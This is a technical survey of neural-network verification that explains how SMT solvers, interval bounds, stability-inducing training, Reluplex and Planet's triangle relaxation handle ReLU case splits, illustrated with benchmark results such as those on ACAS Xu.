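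Even a poor search order adds little work here. Suppose the engine starts in the middle and wrongly makes ReLU 200 inactive. No conflict arises at first, because z₁₉₉ is free. But when the engine decides guard 199, either phase makes u₂₀₀ at least 0.5, contradicting the guess. The two resulting lemmas combine into the clause u₂₀₀ ≥ 0, which the solver can keep for the rest of the search. Two short lemmas per ReLU are enough, or about 600 in total. The clause covers both branches with an atom already in the formula, since u₂₀₀ ≥ 0 is the next guard, whereas a diamond has no atom for the corresponding fact.

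*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) makes this kind of propagation a separate step in its verifier, Planet. In one example, two ReLUs feed a max-pooling neuron. Initial bounds put the first ReLU's output between 0 and 1.5 and the second's between 0.1 and 2, so the second must be active. If the search then makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, and the max-pooling neuron must select the second. Passing bounds through the network like this takes time proportional to the network's size, far less than solving a linear program.

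Trained networks seem to fall between the chain and the diamond. In their ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed the phases of all the others. A single path through the search still contains about 30 splits, enough for a very large tree. Proving the first ACAS Xu property on 41 networks took 1.5 million splits in total.

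### The price of exact arithmetic

Each of these cases also needs an arithmetic check, and exact fractions slow every check. A simplex step, called a pivot, solves one equation for a different variable and substitutes the result into all the others. This involves division, so simple coefficients soon become fractions. One of Monniaux's examples starts from sums such as 2x + 3y, with no coefficient larger than 5. After pivoting, one equation has the coefficients 7/16 and −1/16.

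Solvers speed up rational arithmetic by storing each numerator and denominator as machine integers and switching to longer numbers only when these overflow. According to Monniaux, machine integers are enough for most verification problems, but a solver becomes very inefficient when it often has to use longer numbers.

Neural networks are likely to be among the bad cases. A weight stored in 32-bit floating point can have 24 significant bits, so the product of three weights can have 72, which does not fit in a 64-bit integer. The solver also has many coefficients to update. The weighted sums of an ACAS Xu network give 305 equations (300 for the ReLUs and five for the outputs) over five inputs and 300 ReLU outputs. These equations start with about 13,000 non-zero coefficients, but substitution can increase that number to as many as 305 × 305, or about 93,000. Katz and colleagues report that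 a large network can require millions of pivots.

Exact arithmetic multiplies the time each check takes but does not increase the number of checks. A floating-point solver would still need 2ⁿ lemmas for the sum of absolute values, though it would produce them faster. Researchers have also proposed hybrids that run simplex in floating point and recompute only the final equations exactly. Monniaux notes that an early attempt with an industrial linear-programming solver was disappointing because of the overhead.

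### Early tests of general-purpose solvers

In *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks* (2012), Pulina and Tacchella replaced the sigmoids in their networks with piecewise linear approximations, then called existing SMT solvers. If a counterexample turned out to be false, they refined the approximation and tried again. According to Katz and colleagues, this method could handle networks of at most 20 hidden neurons.

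Katz and colleagues repeated the exercise with ReLUs in 2017. They picked two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each asking whether a certain output could reach a given constant. All eight were satisfiable. The SMT solvers received each ReLU as an if-then-else term, and the time limit was four hours:

| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
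| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, has no if-then-else terms, so the researchers described each phase with variables that must be 0 or 1. For the inactive phase, for instance, the constraint y ≤ M·b forces the output y to zero when b = 0. When b = 1, the constraint has no effect because M is a very large constant. But Gurobi starts by allowing b to be a fraction, and with b = 0.5 the constraint has practically no effect either, so the output is again almost unconstrained until the solver fixes the phase. Gurobi's logs are consistent with this explanation. It finished quickly whenever it needed no case splits and timed out whenever it did.

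These results are historical, and they do not isolate the cost of the conditional. The SMT solvers used exact arithmetic while Reluplex used floating point, and Katz and colleagues attribute the solvers' poor results to both the arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. All the queries were also satisfiable, so the solvers did not have to rule out every case. A lucky choice of phases could have led straight to a solution, so arguments about the number of lemmas do not show that the search had to be long.

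In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) used SMT-LIB conditionals to search for inputs that would reveal tampering with a network. They identified the ReLU branches as the main obstacle to scaling and observed that fixing the phase of one ReLU roughly halves the space of possible solutions.

### Hard problems and missing information

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but encoding them with conditionals can add difficulty that the underlying problem does not have. For example, the maximum of the sum of absolute values can be found in n steps by taking the inputs one at a time. The solver needs 2ⁿ lemmas only because it lacks a suitable atom.

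Ehlers's experiments give some evidence about less artificial networks. The test network, which predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide, had 40 linear neurons, followed by a max-pooling layer, 19 ReLUs and two output ReLUs. Ehlers generated 500 queries about how far an input could change before the prediction did, with a one-hour limit for each. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical, and Z3 was much slower than Yices. Ehlers then added linear inequalities that hold for every input in the query, whatever the ReLUs' phases. This left the network, the property, the conditionals and the correct answers unchanged, but made Yices and Gurobi much faster. On most queries, Gurobi became faster than Planet, the tool designed for the task. Yices remained slower than Planet, though its exact arithmetic makes that comparison slightly unfair. A few redundant inequalities could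 not have helped this much if the problems had been inherently hard.

The `ite` notation does not cause this difficulty, because writing the ReLU as an "or" gives the solver the same atoms and the same difficulty. A formula with many conditionals can also be easy to solve if it contains the right inequalities.

However, extra inequalities cannot remove every exponential case. The networks built from SAT formulas in the previous section force an input x to be 0 or 1 by requiring x − z = 0, where z = ReLU(2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, the strongest linear inequalities that hold for this ReLU are z ≥ 0, z ≥ 2x − 1 and z ≤ x. But z = x satisfies all three for every x in the interval, including ½, so the inequalities do not force x towards 0 or 1 while the guard is undecided. The solver still has to search through truth values, even with better information about individual ReLUs.

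Most of the early difficulty in verifying the ACAS Xu networks was avoidable. The best specialised verifiers now solve every competition query about these networks, partly because hardware is faster, but also because they start with bounds, which supply much of the information that an if-then-else expression alone leaves out.

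## Removing branches before the solver runs

A verifier can calculate initial bounds on a neuron's weighted sum from the ranges of the neuron's inputs, without any search. If both bounds are on the same side of zero, the ReLU can take only one branch, and the verifier can replace the conditional with that branch before calling the solver.

### The interval rule

Suppose each input xᵢ of a neuron lies between lᵢ and hᵢ. The weighted sum u is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. It is largest when they are all at the opposite ends. So u lies between

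l = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over the positive weights) + (sum of wᵢhᵢ over the negative weights)

h = b + (sum of wᵢhᵢ over the positive weights) + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over the negative weights)

For the ReLU there are three possible outcomes:

| Bounds on u | Phase | What replaces y = ite(u ≥ 0, u, 0) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | always active | y = u | l to h |
| h ≤ 0 | always inactive | y = 0 | 0 to 0 |
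| l < 0 < h | undecided | nothing, the conditional stays | 0 to h |

The bounds on y then become the input bounds for the next layer. One pass through the network takes two multiplications per weight, or about 26,000 for an ACAS Xu network, which is far less work than a search.

Dropping a branch this way cannot change the solver's answer, because no allowed input reaches that branch, but it can greatly shorten the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that for activation functions with at most K linear pieces, stabilising d neurons divides the bound on the number of activation patterns by K^d. Stabilising ten ReLUs (K = 2) therefore divides the bound by 1,024, and stabilising ten hard tanh neurons (K = 3) divides it by 59,049.

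There can be fewer independent choices than unstable ReLUs, though. In the sum of absolute values, for example, one sign decides two ReLUs. *SART* (2026) argues more generally that verifiers don't need to use a separate binary variable for every unstable ReLU.

### A program with three ReLUs

Sena and colleagues illustrate the removal of branches with a small program whose inputs are Boolean, so that x and y are each 0 or 1. In slightly condensed form it reads:

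```c
_Bool x = nondet_bool();
_Bool y = nondet_bool();
int a = 2*x - 3*y;
a = a < 0 ? 0 : a;
int b = x + 4*y;
b = b < 0 ? 0 : b;
int f = 3*x + y;
f = f < 0 ? 0 : f;
assert(a <= 2 && b <= 5 && f <= 4);
```

The interval rule gives these ranges for the three sums:

| Sum | Range | Guard | ReLU in SSA form afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 3y | −3 to 2 | undecided | `a2 == (a1 < 0 ? 0 : a1)` |
| x + 4y | 0 to 5 | always false | `b2 == b1` |
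| 3x + y | 0 to 4 | always false | `f2 == f1` |

Two of the three conditionals disappear. In this program the ranges also prove the assertion, since the ReLU outputs cannot exceed 2, 5 and 4, so no solver call is needed. With the stricter assertion `a <= 1`, the solver would have to handle the remaining conditional and find the violation at x = 1 and y = 0.

Sena and colleagues get the simplified program by having ESBMC query the solver about each guard as it goes, a form of incremental solving. Here the interval rule gives the same result without a solver.

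### Folding, slicing and balancing

ESBMC also shortens the formula in three ways that compilers have long used.

Constant folding evaluates expressions whose values are already known. The ReLU for b is initially `b2 == (b1 < 0 ? 0 : b1)`. Once the guard is known to be false, the rule ite(false, s, t) = t reduces this line to `b2 == b1`. Folding alone can also decide a guard if the inputs are constants. With x = 1 and y = 0, the line `a1 == 2*x1 - 3*y1` becomes `a1 == 2`, so `a1 < 0` is false.

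Slicing removes equations that do not affect the assertion. If the program asserted only `f <= 4`, ESBMC would keep the inputs and the two equations for f. It would drop the four equations for a and b, including `a2 == (a1 < 0 ? 0 : a1)`, the one conditional that the bounds could not remove. Slicing works well here because none of the three neurons feeds another. In a complete network, nearly every neuron contributes to every output, so slicing usually removes much less.

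Expression balancing regroups long sums. The line `f1 == 3*x1 + y1` has only two terms, so there is nothing to regroup. But suppose the neuron had two more inputs, v and w. A C program would normally add the terms from left to right:

((3x + y) + 2v) + 5w

Balancing changes this to

(3x + y) + (2v + 5w)

Both versions contain three additions, but the nesting drops from three levels to two. With eight terms, it drops from seven to three. Regrouping never changes an integer or fixed-point sum, even with wrap-around, but a verifier that regroups a floating-point sum may check a slightly different program.

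### Measuring the savings

To find out how much each technique helps, Sena and colleagues switched the techniques on and off one at a time, using the two small networks from their lookup-table experiment. The Iris network has four inputs, seven hidden neurons and three outputs. The vowel network has 25 inputs, hidden layers of ten and four neurons, and five outputs. The researchers checked robustness on 27 input boxes for the Iris network and 25 for the vowel network, each with 8-, 16- and 32-bit fixed-point numbers.

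They first compared four solvers. Bitwuzla and Boolector took nearly the same time, Yices was sometimes two orders of magnitude faster than Boolector, and Z3 struggled to complete most of the runs. With Yices as the solver, the results were:

| Technique | Effect |
|---|---|
| Intervals from Frama-C | Up to two orders of magnitude faster, but only on safe properties |
| ESBMC's own interval analysis | Almost none |
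| Slicing | Slightly faster, mainly on runs that were already short |
| Constant propagation | None |
| Expression simplification | Without it, no query finished within 128 GB of memory |
| Balancing the sums in the C code | Almost none |

Frama-C, an open-source analyser for C programs, calculates a range for every intermediate variable, and the researchers inserted these ranges into the code as extra `assume` statements. The ranges must hold for the arithmetic the program uses. If rounding can push a value slightly outside its stated range, the `assume` excludes a real execution, and the model checker may miss a violation. Sena and colleagues therefore warn that constants in these conditions need careful rounding.

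It makes sense that the ranges helped only when the property was true, because the solver has to rule out every case to prove a property, and each range removes some of them. A single counterexample is enough to refute a property, and no correct range can exclude it. The researchers suggest that their tool found counterexamples easily even without the ranges. They attribute the poor results of ESBMC's own analysis to the fact that it handles only integer variables, while Frama-C also handles floating-point ones.

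Constant propagation had no constant inputs to propagate because robustness properties let every input vary. The researchers expect it to be more useful when an attacker can change only some of the inputs. Balancing the C code made little difference because ESBMC regroups the sums itself as part of its expression simplification. Expression simplification was the only technique that was essential for verifying these networks.

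The experiment provides little evidence about ReLU conditionals, since both networks use lookup tables for tanh or the sigmoid instead of ReLUs. A table benefits from any narrowing of its input range. For example, if a neuron's sum has a range of width 0.5, only about 50 of the 1,201 entries in a table with steps of 0.01 are reachable. A ReLU loses a branch only if the range excludes zero, so the same intervals could help a ReLU network either more or less.

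Sena and colleagues ran their complete method on ReLU networks, and it proved the first ACAS Xu property for all 45 of them. But they did not repeat the one-at-a-time comparison on these networks. They also used a 32-bit format with only four fractional bits, which is coarse enough to round many small weights to zero.

### Why intervals loosen with depth

The interval rule assumes that a neuron's inputs vary independently. This is true in the first layer of a robustness query, where each pixel has its own range, so the bounds there are exact. From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs depend on the same pixels, so the rule may combine values that cannot occur together.

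*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. An input x between 0 and 1 feeds two ReLUs, which receive x + 2 and −x + 2, and the next neuron adds their outputs. The first ReLU outputs between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so the interval rule puts the total between 3 and 5. The total is actually always 4, because reaching 5 would require x to be 1 in the first ReLU and 0 in the second.

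Such slack can make a stable ReLU appear unstable. If the last neuron has a bias of −3.5, its sum is always 0.5 and its ReLU is always active. But the interval rule gives a range of −0.5 to 1.5, so the conditional stays in the formula.

The remedy is to carry expressions through the network as well as numbers. Both ReLUs in the example are always active, so their outputs are exactly x + 2 and −x + 2. Adding these expressions makes x cancel, and the verifier gets 4. This kind of substitution stops at an unstable ReLU, whose output is not a single linear expression. The verifier can still enclose that output between linear expressions, however. If the sum u of an unstable ReLU lies between l and h, its output y never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

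y ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l)

Suppose x is between −1 and 1 and z = ReLU(x), so this ReLU is unstable. A second ReLU has the sum x + 1 and is always active, so its output is v = x + 1. A neuron in the next layer has the sum 2z − v − 0.5. Since 2z and v both range from 0 to 2, the interval rule bounds this sum between −2.5 and 1.5, which doesn't decide the neuron's phase. But the linear upper bound z ≤ (x + 1)/2 means that 2z is at most v, so the sum is at most −0.5 and the neuron is always inactive. The verifier can remove this neuron's conditional even though the phase of the first ReLU is still undecided.

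Xiao and colleagues counted how many ReLUs each method left undecided in a network for the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of ReLUs. Every pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages per image were:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | 61.1 | 188.4 | 70.0 |
| Interval rule with substitution | 61.1 | 186.0 | 43.4 |
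| Linear programming | 61.1 | 185.3 | 31.7 |

The methods give the same results for the first layer and nearly the same results for the second. In the third, the plain interval rule leaves about 38 more ReLUs undecided than linear programming does, which multiplies the worst-case number of combinations by 2³⁸, or about 270 billion.

Better bounds can shorten the search, but they take longer to compute. With linear programming, the verifier may have to solve two problems for each neuron, one for the minimum of its sum and one for the maximum. In one of the larger networks that Xiao and colleagues trained, preparing a query took an average of 157 seconds and solving it took 0.27 seconds.

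### Bounds in front of an SMT solver

Research on explaining automated decisions tests ReLU conditionals more directly. Someone whose loan application has failed may want to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) search for this change with a series of queries about a neural network. They look for an application that gets a different decision within a small distance of the original, and double the distance until they find one. They then use binary search to locate the nearest such application.

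Each query covers a limited region, which keeps the bounds tight. The researchers compute these bounds with linear relaxations and use them to find stable ReLUs. The Z3 formula starts with an "or" for each ReLU. For a stable one, they replace the whole "or" with a single equation, y = u if the ReLU is always active in the region and y = 0 if it is always inactive.

They tested this on three datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs. The method was significantly faster than MACE, their starting point, which also uses an SMT solver but does not remove ReLUs. Part of the speedup may come from starting with small regions, since they describe MACE as using a binary search throughout. Even with the stable ReLUs removed, the remaining conditionals were enough to make Z3 time out on some instances of these 20-neuron networks. The SMT-based methods soon reached their limit as the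 networks grew, while the optimiser Gurobi, using bounds from the same procedure, could handle larger ones.

### Training for stable ReLUs

Bounds can remove a conditional only if the ReLU happens to be stable. Whoever trains the network can make this more likely. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for each ReLU:

−tanh(1 + l·h)

The product l·h is negative if the bounds lie on opposite sides of zero and positive if they lie on the same side. For bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 the penalty is about −0.24, and for 0.5 and 1.5 it is about −0.94. Training minimises the total penalty, so it tends to push both bounds of each ReLU to the same side of zero. The function flattens out for large products, so pushing the bounds further barely lowers the penalty.

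The bounds come from interval arithmetic because they must be quick to compute and differentiable during training. Interval arithmetic may count a stable ReLU as unstable, but never the reverse. The penalty therefore applies to every unstable ReLU and to some stable ones.

Xiao and colleagues combined this with simpler measures. ℓ₁ regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights and drives many of them towards zero, and weight pruning sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. "ReLU pruning" replaces a ReLU with the constant zero if it is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and with its input if it is inactive on fewer than 10%. The results for MNIST, again with pixel changes of up to 0.1, were:

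| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Images proved robust | Average solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,518 | 19.0% | 2,970 s | 99.17% |
| + ℓ₁ regularisation | 505 | 82.2% | 22.0 s | 99.00% |
| + weight pruning | 503 | 89.1% | 11.7 s | 98.99% |
| + ReLU pruning | 278 | 91.6% | 6.4 s | 98.94% |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 94.3% | 0.5 s | 98.68% |

The top row's solving time is not directly comparable with the others because it covers only 100 images and had a limit of an hour per image rather than two minutes. The verifier used Gurobi to solve a mixed-integer program that needs a 0/1 variable for each unstable ReLU, much as an SMT solver has to decide a guard. Ordinary regularisation accounted for much of the improvement, and adding the stability penalty made solving another 13 times faster.

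On harder tasks, accuracy falls more. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 666 to 54, and the share of images proved robust rose from 7.1% to 20.3%. Test accuracy, however, fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. The new network may not be more robust than the old one, even though the verifier could prove more images robust. Counterexamples and misclassifications showed that at most 22.7% of images could be robust for the new network. For the old network, so many queries timed out that the true figure could be anywhere from 7.1% to 31.3%.

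The penalty also depends on bounds for one particular radius. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, don't use bounds. During training they search for a nearby image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from the original, then adjust the weights to reduce the difference. They measure the difference at each hidden layer by comparing the directions of the two images' vectors of weighted sums.

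They trained MNIST networks for a radius of 0.3 and gave α,β-CROWN two minutes per property. At a radius of 0.2, 68.7% of the neurons in their largest network were stable, compared with 4.3% in a network trained with Xiao and colleagues' penalty. The verifier proved 46.3% of the properties for their network and 1.5% for the other. At a radius of 0.3, more than half the neurons in their network were still stable, but the verifier could not prove any of the properties. A high percentage of stable neurons is not enough if the network is so large that thousands of neurons are still unstable.

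The comparison may be unfair to the older method. Liu and colleagues report proving only 7.0% of properties with the stability penalty on the smallest network at radius 0.3, while Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.7% on a small network of their own. Xiao and colleagues also used the regularisation and pruning steps, which could explain much of the difference.

Another option is to replace some ReLUs with linear functions, which have no guard and so need no branch. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, do this for unstable ReLUs whose wide ranges and large outgoing weights most affect the next layer, then train the slope and constant term of each linear function. For the other unstable ReLUs, they add a penalty based on the slope of the upper line, h/(h − l). A slope near 0 means that the ReLU is almost always inactive and a slope near 1 that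 it is almost always active, so the penalty pushes the slope away from ½.

Training networks to be easy to analyse is also useful outside verification. Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a complicated function and then use an optimiser to find the input with the best output, which again requires a binary variable for each unstable ReLU. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, penalises wide bounds, unstable neurons and loose linear relaxations during training. This reduced solving times by up to four orders of magnitude while keeping accuracy competitive. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark for such training methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses one architecture with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained in three ways, and sets a short time limit to reward networks that are quick to verify.

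All these methods produce a new network, and a proof about the new network does not carry over to the original. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises this objection and instead looks for ReLUs that become stable in the original network as the search narrows the region. The objection does not matter to a developer who can deploy the retrained network, but it rules out retraining for anyone checking a network already in use.

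### Fixing phases from a profile

Another option is to guess the phases. Docena and colleagues, who used Z3 to search for inputs that would reveal tampering, ran the training data through the network and counted how often each ReLU was active. In a toy network run on 1,000 inputs, one ReLU was inactive every time and another was inactive 623 times and active 377 times, so "inactive" is a weak guess for the second.

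Their method works as follows:

1. Fix every ReLU in its more frequent phase. This replaces the conditional with y = u or y = 0 and adds the matching condition, u ≥ 0 or u < 0.
2. Ask the solver for a solution.
3. If it does not find one, restore the conditional of the ReLU with the weakest preference and try again.

The formula starts with no ReLU conditionals and describes a single activation pattern. Each restored conditional allows more patterns. Because the formula always keeps the sign conditions, any solution is also a solution of the original query. The formula is an under-approximation, covering only some of the network's possible behaviour. If it is unsatisfiable, a solution may still exist in a pattern that the fixed phases exclude. The method can therefore find violations, but it cannot prove that there are none until it has restored every conditional that bounds have not eliminated.

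A ReLU that was inactive on all 1,000 inputs might still be active on another allowed input, and only a bound can rule that out. Xiao and colleagues' ReLU pruning uses similar counts, but it changes the network to match them, so the simplified formula is exact for the pruned network.

Docena and colleagues describe their search as complete because it eventually restores all the ReLUs. However, the published algorithm returns "unsat" after restoring the last one, without solving the full formula. One more call to the solver would fix this. Each attempt in the experiments also had a time limit, and an attempt that times out does not rule anything out.

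The method worked well for finding solutions. The researchers tried six networks with three hidden layers each, trained to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. Z3 solved two of the six with the complete formula, and five with the profile and a limit of 20 seconds per attempt. On the smallest network, with 60 ReLUs, the profile slowed the search from 71 seconds to 111 because the first five attempts failed. On a network with 120 ReLUs, where Z3 had run out of resources on the complete formula, the second attempt succeeded after 36 seconds in total, with 119 of the ReLUs still fixed.

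## Treating ReLU as a constraint instead of a conditional

With the if-then-else encoding, the theory solver has no link between a ReLU's input u and its output z until the SAT engine decides the guard. Three other methods provide a link from the start. Reluplex adds the ReLU to the theory as a new kind of constraint. Linear relaxation adds inequalities that hold in both phases. Mixed-integer programming encodes the phase as a variable that must be 0 or 1 in the final solution but may take values in between during the search.

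### A ReLU predicate

Katz and colleagues extend linear real arithmetic with a new atom, ReLU(u, z), which is true exactly when z = max(0, u). A network then becomes a conjunction of linear equations, bounds and one ReLU atom per neuron. Because this formula contains no disjunctions, the SAT engine initially has no cases to choose between.

Simplex allows variables to violate their bounds during the search, and Reluplex also allows u and z to temporarily violate z = max(0, u). Once every variable is within its bounds, Reluplex picks a violated ReLU constraint and repairs it by setting either u to z or z to max(0, u). If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds, Reluplex runs more simplex steps.

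The paper's example has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

u₁ = x, u₂ = −x, y = z₁ + z₂

The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 such that y is between 0.5 and 1. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input. These equations actually give y = |x|, but the two agree on this range.)

Each equation gets an extra variable that measures its error, and the bounds on that variable are both zero:

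a₁ = u₁ − x, a₂ = u₂ + x, a₃ = y − z₁ − z₂

Simplex can directly change only the variables on the right-hand sides, and those on the left then follow. To change a left-hand variable, it first pivots, so that the variable swaps sides with one of the others in its equation. Starting with every variable at zero, Reluplex goes through these states:

| Last change | x | u₁ | z₁ | u₂ | z₂ | y | What is still wrong |
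|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with z₁, reset a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ ≠ max(0, u₁) |
| Repair the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with u₂, reset a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

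Three pivots and one ReLU repair produce the solution x = 0.5. Reluplex never had to choose a phase.

Repairs alone could cycle forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold that worked well in experiments. A split only changes a bound, to u ≥ 0 in one case and u ≤ 0 in the other. If Reluplex split every ReLU before doing any arithmetic, it would produce the same 2^N linear problems as the conditional encoding.

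Reluplex also tightens bounds as it runs. It applies the interval rule to each equation to bound the left-hand variable, and every pivot changes the equations, which can produce new bounds. The ReLU must be active if the lower bound of u or z becomes positive, and inactive if the upper bound of u becomes negative, so Reluplex doesn't need to split on it in either case.

Every z also starts with a lower bound of zero, which the two clauses for a conditional do not provide. With this bound, Reluplex can refute the earlier query z₁ + z₂ < 2.7 without a split.

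### What Reluplex achieved on ACAS Xu

For each ACAS Xu property, Katz and colleagues report the total number of splits and the deepest nesting of splits, averaged over the networks. Dividing the totals by the number of networks gives:

| Property | Situation | Networks | Splits per network | Deepest nesting | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and slow, at any angle | 41 | 37,000 | 47 | 2.7 hours |
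| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching | 42 | 1,240 | 22 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and moving away | 42 | 570 | 21 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | Intruder far away, in most directions | 1 | 548,000 | 50 | 50 hours |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | 1 | 117,000 | 69 | 11 hours |

Reluplex found a counterexample to property 8 and proved the others on the networks listed. For property 1, it made 37,000 splits, and the search went 47 levels deep. A complete tree of that depth would have about 10¹⁴ leaves, so most branches ended early. The paths were also short compared with the 300 ReLUs in each network.

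The size of the input region explains much of the difference in solving time between properties. Property 3 restricts the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the angle to the intruder to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. Property 1 leaves both angles unrestricted. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, covers the full range of all five inputs. Robustness tests around individual points showed the same effect. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at a radius of 0.1.

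Reluplex gained some of its speed from floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce errors into a proof. After every 5,000 pivots, the program checked its current values against the original equations. If the accumulated error exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the current equations from the original ones. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this check increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are correct.

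### The triangle relaxation

A proof may need facts that the new predicate does not provide. For example, in the sum of absolute values, pᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) and qᵢ = ReLU(−xᵢ) cannot both be 1. But Reluplex, as published, bounds each variable separately, so it allows pᵢ = qᵢ = 1 until the sign of xᵢ is fixed. The number of cases still doubles with each added input.

What is missing is a relation between a ReLU's input and its output that holds in both phases. Suppose bounds on u are available, with l < 0 < h. The graph of y = max(0, u) then runs from (l, 0) along the axis to (0, 0), and from there up to (h, h). The smallest convex region that contains the graph is the triangle with these three corners. Each side gives one inequality:

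- y ≥ 0, for the side from (l, 0) to (0, 0)
- y ≥ u, for the side from (0, 0) to (h, h)
- y ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l), for the side from (l, 0) to (h, h)

The third side rises by h over a horizontal distance of h − l, so its slope is h/(h − l). All three inequalities are linear in u and y because l and h are constants.

In the sum of absolute values, every ReLU has an input between −1 and 1, so the third inequality becomes y ≤ (u + 1)/2. For the two ReLUs of input i this means

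pᵢ ≤ (1 + xᵢ)/2

qᵢ ≤ (1 − xᵢ)/2

Adding the two lines cancels xᵢ and leaves pᵢ + qᵢ ≤ 1, the inequality the solver lacked. With one such inequality for each input, simplex can refute the query y ≥ n + 0.5 in a single call, without deciding any guard.

A user can add the triangle to an ordinary SMT query and keep the conditional. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, the extra line is:

```
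(assert (and (>= y 0) (>= y u) (<= (* 2 y) (+ u 1))))
```

It follows from the conditional and the bounds, so it cannot change the answer.

On its own, though, the triangle only approximates the ReLU. At u = 0 a ReLU outputs 0, while the triangle allows any value from 0 to −lh/(h − l), which is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1. A solution of the relaxed problem may therefore not be a real counterexample. Halving both bounds halves the gap between the triangle's upper limit and the ReLU's output at u = 0.

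No linear inequality in u and y can improve on the triangle for a single ReLU, but the triangles for a group of ReLUs may still allow outputs that the network cannot produce. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always returns x. Suppose the query asks whether its output can exceed x by 0.4 for some x between −1 and 1. The triangles allow this because, at x = 0, the first ReLU may return 0.5 and the second 0. Splitting once on the sign of x refutes the query, since each ReLU then has a fixed phase and the output is exactly x. If a network sums this excess over n independent inputs, the number of cases can again double with each input.

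### Planet

Ehlers built the verifier Planet around this relaxation in 2017. Planet first computes bounds with the interval rule and sets up a triangle for every ReLU. It then uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest values each neuron can take under all the constraints together. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which can tighten the bounds further, so Planet repeats the process until the improvements become small.

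Because the linear program includes the query, the resulting bounds apply only to possible counterexamples, not to every allowed input. This is enough for the search, and the bounds can be much tighter.

Planet's SAT solver fixes ReLU phases one at a time. Before each new choice, Planet checks whether a linear program has a solution. The program encodes ReLUs with fixed phases exactly and uses the triangle relaxation for the others. If there is no solution, Planet can discard every way of completing the current choices. With plain conditionals, the undecided ReLUs would barely constrain the linear program.

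If the program has a solution, Planet looks for one that makes the undecided outputs as small as possible. The two lower sides of the triangle are the graph of the ReLU, so minimising an output tends to put the ReLU's input and output values on the graph. Many undecided ReLUs then have correct values without a split.

Planet relaxes max pooling too. Let d be the largest of the values c₁, …, cₖ, whose lower bounds are l₁, …, lₖ. Then d is at least as large as each cᵢ, and

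c₁ + … + cₖ ≥ d + (l₁ + … + lₖ) − max(l₁, …, lₖ)

This holds because one of the values equals d and each of the others is at least its own lower bound.

The collision-prediction tests described earlier showed that these inequalities also sped up Yices and Gurobi. Ehlers tried Planet on handwritten digits as well, with a simplified image network that had 48 max-pooling neurons of 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs. This gives 16⁴⁸ × 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰ combinations of phases. (The paper gives 2¹⁶², which appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

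In one series of queries, Planet looked for an image that the network would score as a 2 by a given margin over every other digit:

| Margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | Image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | No answer | 4 hours (limit) |
| 50 | No such image | 4 min 41 s |

The largest possible margin must lie between 30 and 50, and the queries close to it are the hard ones. Queries about the sum of absolute values also became hard near the true maximum. Robustness queries became abruptly harder as the allowed pixel change grew. Planet proved in under two minutes that changing the inner pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4, but at 12% it timed out after four hours.

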